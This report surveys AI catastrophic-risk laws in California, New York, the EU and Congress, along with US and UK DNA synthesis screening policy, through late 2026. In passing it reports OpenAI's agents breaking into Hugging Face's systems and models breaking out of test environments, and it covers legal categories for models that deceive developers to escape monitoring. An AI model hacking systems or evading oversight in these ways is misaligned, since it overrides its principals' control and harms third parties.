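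Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced the original article with one based on California's SB 53, and the new definition of catastrophic risk, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, matches California's almost word for word. The casualty threshold fell from 100 to 50, which is stricter by itself, but the amendments also removed the ban on release. Maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

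New York kept some differences from California's law. The amendment published by the New York State Senate gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives 15 days. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers. Each of these developers must file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in the state. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can write further reporting rules. A separate New York State Senate bill would require the office to set minimum standards for the developers' frameworks by July 2028.

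The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 no company has to comply yet. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law modelled on the other two (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It requires yearly independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*), a step California's legislators had considered and dropped.

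### Europe's "systemic risk"

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the term "systemic risk" for a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can designate other models, and the Act sets no minimum revenue.

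The EU AI Act mentions CBRN weapons only in its preamble. More detail appears in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the code or by other means. Signatories must assess four named risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, meaning the large-scale or targeted distortion of people's beliefs and behaviour. The state laws have no equivalent of the harmful manipulation category.

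The Code describes CBRN risk as enabling attacks or accidents, including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious people or significantly increasing the harm they could do. This is broader than California's clause because it covers accidents and sets no minimum number of deaths. By relying largely on the word "significantly" rather than on numerical thresholds like those in the American laws, the Code leaves more to the regulator's judgement.

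The Act requires companies to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Signatories of the Code must also decide what level of risk they will accept and hold a model back if its risk exceeds that level. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models sold before August 2025 into line.

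| Text | Term | Weapons clause | Harm threshold | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | "Critical harm" | A model causes or "materially enables" the creation or use of a CBRN weapon | "Mass casualties" | Information an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere |
| SB 53, in force | "Catastrophic risk" | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property losses, in one incident | Similar information available outside foundation models; lawful federal activity; no material contribution |
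| RAISE Act as amended, from January 2027 | "Catastrophic risk" | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, plus university research |
| EU AI Act and Code, in force | "Systemic risk" | Enabling CBRN attacks or accidents, for example by significantly lowering barriers | No number; "significant impact" | AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes |

### Sixty deaths

Suppose that in February 2027 a man with modest scientific training makes a chemical weapon with detailed help from a chatbot and kills 60 people in a railway station. The help went well beyond anything in a textbook. The chatbot's developer has annual revenue of $20 billion, trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, and sells it in California, New York and the EU.

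In California, the attack counts as a critical safety incident because it kills more than 50 people, and the company must tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York gives the company 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that such an incident has happened. Under the EU's Code, a signatory must send a first report within ten days of learning that its model was involved in a death. If the attacker is still at large and likely to strike again, both state laws also require the company to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours. All these deadlines depend on somebody connecting the attack to the chatbot, which could take investigators months.

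Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act punishes the company for the deaths themselves. If it followed its framework, reported on time and told the truth, it owes no penalty under either law, however weak the framework was. If it broke one of those duties, California could seek up to $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. The European Commission would also have to prove a breach, but EU law requires companies to reduce the risk, so the Commission could argue that the safeguards were inadequate even if the company had followed its own rules. Bereaved families in the United States would have to rely on ordinary liability law, which both state acts leave in place.

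Small changes to the scenario would change the outcome under the two state laws. If the attack had killed 40 people and seriously injured no one, neither state would treat it as a catastrophe, but the EU would still expect a report. Two unconnected attacks that killed 30 people each would probably fail the "single incident" test. If the chatbot had only repeated a public manual, the exclusion for public information would apply in both states.

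If police arrested the man the day before, with a workable plan and the ingredients in his garage, neither state would normally require a report, because no harm would have occurred. Yet the arrest would give regulators better evidence about AI and weapons than almost anything they have now.

### Enforcement in California

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The break-in involved no weapons and injured no one. Three of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident require injury, death or a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the act, which it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin,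 2026).

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation that month. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records a subpoena to OpenAI on 29 September. Bonta sued on 15 November, and his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) sets out his allegation that OpenAI had endangered and misled the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the claims as deception and public nuisance. Nuisance is a far older legal doctrine than SB 53, and it does not require a prosecutor to show 50 casualties.

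The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained in September that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, but released its Astra models without them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, California could seek a penalty under SB 53 even though no catastrophe has occurred. This is the act's main practical strength. Its definition of catastrophe determines what a company must write about, and the company can then break the law by not doing what it said it would.

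### Why the drafters put weapons first

California's legislators wrote in the act's findings that advanced AI might pose catastrophic risks through "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". They did not mention chemical, radiological or nuclear attacks there, but the act's weapons clause covers these as well as biological weapons. The most likely explanation is that they adopted the official CBRN grouping whole, as President Biden's order and several company frameworks had done. New York's legislators kept the sentence about catastrophic risks in their own findings but cut the examples.

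The findings also describe the companies' frameworks as an existing "industry best practice". The largest developers were already testing for biological misuse, so a law that made them publish their thresholds required little new work. That mattered after Newsom, who had wanted rules based on evidence, vetoed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts appointed after the veto, recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which companies would design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and the state would check that evidence.

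Laws that focus on weapons are also easier to draft. Helping someone build a nerve agent has no lawful purpose that a company would want to defend, whereas a rule on persuasion or misinformation soon raises free speech objections. A definition based on deaths gives courts something they can count. A high threshold of harm also reassures smaller companies that the law is not meant for them, which the California legislature listed among its aims.

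### What the definition leaves out

Critics had complained that SB 1047 neglected more immediate harms, and the same complaint applies to SB 53. A chatbot could contribute to far more than 50 deaths in a year without meeting the definition, because each death is a separate incident. The definition also excludes biased decisions about loans or benefits.

Supporters of a narrow definition can fairly answer that SB 53 leaves existing duties in place, and that separate rules cover discrimination, fraud and defective products. The EU's definition is wide enough to include fundamental rights and manipulation, which makes it much harder for a company to apply before it releases a model.

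That answer works for the frameworks but not for incident reports. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53, that the act is meant to produce evidence so that legislators act neither too early nor too late. They conclude that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that runs the reporting system, so they know the subject well but are not all outsiders to it.

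If weapons incidents are reported only after mass casualties, regulators will collect almost no data on them. The five cases of biological misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 would not have been reportable, since nobody was hurt. California could keep its threshold of 50 casualties for deciding which risks belong in a framework and set a much lower one for incident reports, which would also cover foiled attacks. The EU already uses a separate threshold for reporting, under which a single death can count as a serious incident.

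### The federal proposals

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before release, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. Its list of dangers includes weaponisation by foreign adversaries or terrorists, loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, and damage to civil liberties and the labour market, with no casualty threshold. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation a year later.

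In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, circulated a draft AI bill that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill's main duties, which would increase with a developer's size, are independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

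In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control; chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons are not listed.

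Anthropic's draft would use California's numbers to limit the government's power to intervene, whereas SB 53 uses them to determine what companies must assess and report. The word "imminent" makes that limit severe. Officials might be able to show that a model gives expert help with a pathogen, but they could rarely show that someone is about to use it, and by then a company might have published the weights. Anthropic called its proposals sensible and said Congress should act on them. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. That criticism is persuasive with respect to the blocking power.

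By early December the leading proposals had become stricter. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests | Main power over release | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill, without Obernolte as a formal backer |
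| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat) | Independent organisations | Licence required before release | Announced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Must meet federal standards; the commerce secretary can block release | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs justified it by citing models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and did not mention biological weapons. The draft would let officials limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against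 other people. That rule might not cover the 60 deaths in the railway station, since a chatbot that helps a poisoner is doing what its user asked.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately. None of the three proposals is law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

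## Biosecurity in US and British policy, 2025–2026

Because Congress has passed no broad law on frontier AI, American policy on AI and biological weapons can change with the president. Donald Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The revocation ended the requirement to report large training runs but left the April 2024 framework for screening DNA orders in place. Screening remained policy, and in November 2026 the Trump administration replaced the framework with stricter rules.

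A White House official told The Washington Post in August 2026 that the administration's commitment to addressing AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing". The administration's written policies mostly support that claim, but its record on staffing, deadlines and funding supports it much less.

### Fewer people to do the work

By the end of Biden's term, a team of about 30 people coordinated the federal agencies that deal with biological hazards and gave scientific advice to senior officials. After Trump returned, the administration cut the team, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which summarises the Washington Post's report, the administration also closed the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy and a health security unit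 in the National Security Council. It broke up parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office that handled biological threats.

These details come from three former officials, who may well have disliked the changes. But the White House official who replied to the Post called Biden's policy limited and did not address the staffing changes. The administration reopened the pandemic office in spring 2026, after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

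Some expertise moved elsewhere, including to the Pentagon, where a former health official who led the first Trump administration's effort to produce a COVID-19 vaccine now works on using AI to develop defences against pandemics and biological attacks. OpenAI has briefed the White House and about six agencies on biological risks, and in July 2025 it hosted a biodefence meeting with more than 50 government experts. Such briefings are useful, but an administration with few specialists of its own is less able to challenge what a company tells it.

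### Executive Order 14292 and the AI Action Plan

Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research", on 5 May 2025. The argument over the origin of COVID-19 influenced the order more than AI did. Its main target was "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily or kill more of the people it infects. The order required the National Institutes of Health and other funding agencies to pause or review projects that might qualify.

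The order also gave the White House science office 90 days, until early August, to revise or replace Biden's 2024 screening framework. According to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, a commentary from the think tank AEI, the order called for ways to enforce the framework and a strategy covering buyers without federal money. The strategy mattered more because the 2024 framework had not applied to those buyers.

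The administration connected screening to AI in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. A section called "Invest in Biosecurity" recommended that the government:

- require institutions with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and enforce this instead of relying on suppliers' own assurances;
- work with industry on a way for suppliers to share data about fraudulent or malicious customers;
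- have CAISI, the renamed US testing institute, develop and update national security tests of AI models with other agencies and researchers.

Of the biosecurity measures in the July 2025 AI Action Plan, the evaluation of frontier AI models for national security risks moved fastest, through agreements between the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and developers. The requirement that federally funded institutions buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screen orders had to wait for a new screening policy, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was supposed to finish less than two weeks after the plan came out.

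### An AI system to verify the bioweapons ban

In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. This was a notable change, because the United States had ended years of negotiations on an inspection scheme for the treaty by rejecting the draft in 2001.

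The speech did not explain how the system would work. AI could plausibly search more trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for signs of a hidden programme than human analysts can read. But the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and the evidence of which one a laboratory is making is often inside the building. There are also few confirmed violations from which a model could learn the difference.

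Getting governments to trust the system would be even harder, because a government accused of breaking the treaty would have little reason to accept the output of a model that a rival had built. An AI system could help inspectors decide where to look, but it would be a poor substitute for on-site inspections.

### The July 2026 research policy

The first major policy to come out of Executive Order 14292 was the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, published in July 2026. In an article quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, set out its principles: some research is too risky to pursue, everyone in biomedical research must assess and monitor risks, and researchers, institutions and funders are accountable for reporting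 them.

虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report, describes the main changes. Earlier rules focused on particular pathogens, such as those with pandemic potential, but the new policy appears to cover all pathogens. It bars federal funding for seven kinds of work, including experiments that could help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system, and re-creating extinct pathogens such as the 1918 flu virus. It also bars funding for "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, which could in theory threaten all living things.

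An independent board will review projects that might fall into these categories, replacing reviews by the agencies that pay for the research. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from new federal life sciences grants for five years. The administration also wants to manage risky research that receives no federal money, but it needs Congress to pass a law first.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy applies to computer-based research, including work with AI, when scientists plan to make or modify a dangerous agent as a result. It does not prohibit purely computational work, even developing models that could design new pathogens, unless the project involves a country or organisation of concern. This exemption protects much harmless research and suits the administration's Genesis Mission, a programme launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. It also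 means that a federally funded team could build and publish a risky design tool without breaking this policy.

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the vague wording would complicate the rules. One was Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight. He told a magazine, in a report that 虎嗅网 republished, that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

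The paused projects give the critics some support. Agencies paused 40 in 2025, and the new policy kept them paused. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Stopping such work may delay treatments, and it does little to guard against the contagious, engineered pathogens that people fear AI could help create.

### Fifteen months without a replacement

The screening policy took even longer. In June 2025 the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a group of scientists and companies, sent the science office detailed advice. *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025) recommended that, from January 2026, federal grantees buy only from suppliers whose screening had passed an outside test. The August deadline went by without a new framework.

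At a House hearing on AI and biotechnology in December 2025, the chair, Pennsylvania Republican John Joyce, praised the administration's efforts. But he said the government must keep assessing whether its safeguards were "adequate in an era of rapidly advancing AI technology", according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025).

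The delay made it hard for universities and suppliers to plan. The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, still had its notice about a coming replacement online in September 2026. A supplier deciding whether to buy better screening software knew the rules would change but not how.

The loss of specialist staff is an obvious possible cause of the delay, though there is no direct evidence for it. The task was also harder than Biden's, because the new framework needed a system for checking suppliers' statements of compliance. Under the old one, a supplier could post such a statement on its own website.

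### The June 2026 open letter

On 3 June 2026, technologists, biologists and former officials published an open letter asking Congress to make DNA screening mandatory. The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, organised it with the Institute for Progress. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed. Quartz (2026) also lists Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe among the signatories.

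The signers saw "a real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that had kept attackers from obtaining biological weapons. They wanted every seller to screen orders and record exactly what it sold, so investigators could trace the source of an attack. Two DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation called the proposal "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial".

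The proposal was uncontroversial partly because the AI executives were asking for requirements that another industry would pay to meet, and a DNA company that already screens would benefit if its cheaper competitors had to do the same. Neither interest makes the proposal wrong, since screening works whether an attacker learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a university course.

Three weeks later Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, quoted the letter when he wrote to the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about AI and synthetic DNA. Ossoff (2026) also cited research in which people had retrained AI models to design toxic molecules, the kind of experiment that had started the debate in 2022.

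### How NSTM-6 works

The White House issued the *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, also known as NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. It applies to anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, including organisations that get the money through another grantee. Accounts by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a research training organisation, describe a chain of checks:

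1. **NIST sets the standard.** The agency decides what good screening requires. It also maintains the list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and the algorithm for identifying them.
2. **NIST tests the screeners.** A screener is the service or software that compares an order with the list. NIST verifies that it works, and will also carry out adversarial tests of screeners and suppliers.
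3. **The government certifies suppliers.** The health department, working with the agriculture department, publishes a list of "Adherent Suppliers". Grantees may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them only from this list.
4. **The supplier checks the customer.** It has to verify who is buying and whether the customer is legitimate.
5. **The screener checks the order.** Every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the individual building blocks of DNA and RNA, must go through a verified screener.
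6. **Somebody follows up.** The screener reports flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern that it cannot resolve. Suppliers keep their records for at least eight years.

Suppose a university laboratory on a federal grant orders DNA encoding part of a dangerous virus for vaccine research. The screener flags and reports the order, although the scientist has done nothing wrong. The supplier confirms that the customer works at the university and has a good reason for the order, then ships it. If a customer can't explain an order, the supplier should withhold the DNA and tell the authorities why.

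The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in the buyer's laboratory. Their users do not send orders to a supplier who could screen them, so the machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

Because compliance affects whether the government will pay a grantee, violations can fall under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A violator can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control purchasing centrally.

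The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, and they will take full effect in October 2027. That is 21 months after the date the Engineering Biology Research Consortium had recommended for outside testing, and more than four years after Dario Amodei's warning to the Senate.

### Stricter than Biden's framework

NSTM-6 is stronger than the 2024 framework it replaced. When the OSTP released that framework, it said it wanted "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, but suppliers largely vouched for themselves. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025), a guide to the framework, explains that suppliers could choose their own screening software. They compared orders with dangerous sequences 200 nucleotides at a time.

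Biden's framework had already scheduled the move to 50 nucleotides for October 2026. Checking shorter pieces makes it harder to slip a dangerous sequence past the software. It also produces more false alarms for people to investigate, because harmless organisms share many short sequences with harmful ones.

Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, considered the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy and expected it to make misuse harder, but found some key terms vague. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of *Science* magazine's reporting, quotes both (王, 2026).

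### The buyers it does not cover

The biggest gap is that NSTM-6 applies only to recipients of federal money. Private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do no screening. The policy therefore leaves out some of the people of most concern, since someone planning an attack does not need a federal grant, and scientists who have one have already given the government their names, employers and research plans.

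The policy should still lead to some screening of customers it does not cover, because a supplier with both kinds of customer may find it simpler to screen everyone. Esvelt hopes that companies will do so. The White House says in the policy that agencies should encourage screening of all orders, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that the policy provides no way to achieve this. Suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Officials acknowledge in the preamble that responsible companies have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards.

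Other gaps are technical. Esvelt worries that a buyer could split an order among several suppliers so that no company sees anything alarming. Gronvall notes that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, although many older machines are already in laboratories. The government encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs. Scientists can also alter existing DNA instead of ordering it from scratch, which screening does not detect.

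NIST has warned that current screening software might miss dangerous sequences designed by AI models. NSTM-6 makes suppliers and their customers responsible for compliance, but not necessarily the developers of the AI models. NIST could test screening software against AI-designed sequences, but it would have to keep updating the tests as design tools improve.

### The bills in Congress

In January 2026, nine months before NSTM-6, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to cover private buyers. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would apply to anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and to sellers of the machines that make it. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules and would review them at least every two years.

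The bill also aims to detect orders split among suppliers. Companies would report suspicious requests to a shared system that protects customers' privacy and can match pieces of the same sequence. The Commerce Department would run audits and surprise tests. Universities with good records could get faster reviews, and clearly harmless products could be exempt from customer checks.

| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 | S. 3741 |
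|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Buyers with federal life sciences funding | The same group | All sellers to buyers in the United States |
| Shortest sequence | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides | Left to the Commerce Department |
| Proof of compliance | Supplier's own statement | NIST tests and a government list | Audits and surprise tests |
| Records | Three years | At least eight years | No explicit rule |
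| Main penalty | Loss of eligibility for funding | Loss of funding, for up to five years | Up to $500,000 for a person, $750,000 for a company |
| Status, December 2026 | Replaced | Full force in October 2027 | Not passed |

The open letter's signers had asked for both screening and record-keeping, but the Senate bill does not explicitly require record-keeping. The bill would also override earlier voluntary guidance, and it leaves unclear what would happen to a binding funding condition such as NSTM-6. If it passed as written, federally funded laboratories might have to follow two sets of rules.

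The Office of Senator Cotton lists endorsements from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology and from several companies that sell or screen DNA, including Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the momentum behind screening to this industry support, bipartisan agreement on national security, and recent biosecurity incidents. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies gain too much influence over the rules that govern them. This is a real risk when existing suppliers help decide which checks a new competitor must pass.

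A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) describes it as a bipartisan measure on the security of DNA and RNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", and lists it as before the Energy and Commerce Committee. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine the two bills early in 2027 and extend the rules to American sales abroad, which S. 3741 leaves out. Even if the combined bill passed in March 2027, a one-year deadline would give the Commerce Department until spring 2028 to issue the rules.

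California may legislate before Congress does. OpenAI has endorsed AB 1864, a state bill on safeguards against AI-enabled biological threats, as part of its plan to support state laws until Congress acts.

### Who pays for the checks

NSTM-6 depends heavily on NIST. Suppliers can't use a verified screener until NIST has verified one, and grantees can't buy from certified suppliers until the government has certified some. If NIST falls behind, the government will have to postpone the October 2027 date or leave scientists with very few places to buy DNA.

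NIST's duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding", and the White House did not provide enough money with it. Endy said the agency had a great deal to do in a short time, with no guarantee of funding. NIST has a head start because its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* programme was already working on screening standards. Esvelt also expects a heavy new workload for universities' biosafety officers.

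Like Biden's 2023 order, S. 3741 provides no new money, although it would give the Commerce Department and NIST a long list of tasks.

Another bill, H.R. 3029, has advanced further in Congress than either of the screening bills. Sponsored by Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, it would authorise NIST to research screening and bring government and industry together to develop standards, according to the House Science Committee. BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025) shows that it went from the House to the Senate in July 2026. The bill would give NIST's work firmer legal support but would not require any company to screen.

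Gronvall supports screening but regards it as one measure among many, and would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Both would help in any serious epidemic, natural or deliberate, but they need continuous staffing and money, which the administration has found harder to supply than new rules.

### Britain

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with less upheaval than in the United States. The institute continued much the same work.

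Britain has relied on guidance from October 2024 for screening DNA orders. The *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covers both buyers and sellers. It aims to reduce accidental and deliberate misuse while "enabling and championing legitimate use". Companies are not legally required to follow it, and the government would need further legal powers to make screening mandatory.

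American policy may have some effect in the meantime. Hopkins counts Britain, the European Union and New Zealand among the places pursuing similar measures, and argues that access to the American market could spread screening without a treaty. A British supplier that wants to sell to a federally funded American laboratory will have to meet NIST's standards, and might then apply the same checks to its British customers. Suppliers with no American customers would not have this incentive.

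## The competition between weapons, cyber and loss-of-control risks

NSTM-6, the DNA screening policy of November 2026, covers only biology, and President Trump's order on frontier AI, signed five months earlier, covers only hacking. In the months between them, six companies signed a White House accord that covers biology, hacking and AI models that enter computer systems without being told to. President Biden's 2023 order had included weapons, hacking and loss of control in one definition and listed weapons first.

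### Eight texts compared

The table compares eight instruments by the order in which they list risks and by what obliges somebody to act. The order is a rough sign of what the drafters worried about most. The entry for Executive Order 14409 follows the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and the entry for the White House Accord follows Mascellino's summary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

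| Instrument | Risks named, in order | What triggers a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; evading human control | Training compute: developers report to the government (revoked January 2025) |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control in general; then cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation | Nothing |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons; evading human oversight | Nothing |
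| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Mainly training compute: signatories assess all four risks |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by unsupervised AI; evading control | Training compute and revenue: developers publish a framework. Certain incidents: they report to the state |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Cyberattacks | Nothing for companies; a hacking test decides which models qualify for voluntary review |
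| White House Accord, September 2026 | Cybersecurity; biosecurity; chemical threats; unintended access to systems | Nothing in law |
| NSTM-6, November 2026 | Biological threats | Federal life sciences funding: grantees buy from certified DNA suppliers |

Four of the five texts from before 2026 put weapons first, while the two general AI texts from 2026 put hacking first. But under Biden's order, the European code and SB 53, a developer's obligations depend mainly on how much computing power it uses, rather than on weapons risk. Executive Order 14409 is the only one of the eight texts that uses a test for a dangerous capability to decide which models it covers, and it doesn't require any company to take part.

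The order in which a text lists risks can be a misleading guide to its priorities. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts with weapons, but the act's opening findings start with hacking. Drafters also borrow from one another, so "CBRN" recurs partly out of habit. The texts range from a declaration by 28 countries to a condition on research grants, and all three from 2026 come from one administration, so they are better evidence of changes in Washington's priorities than in the world's.

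### The policy effect of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

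Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI soon had a model with comparable capabilities.

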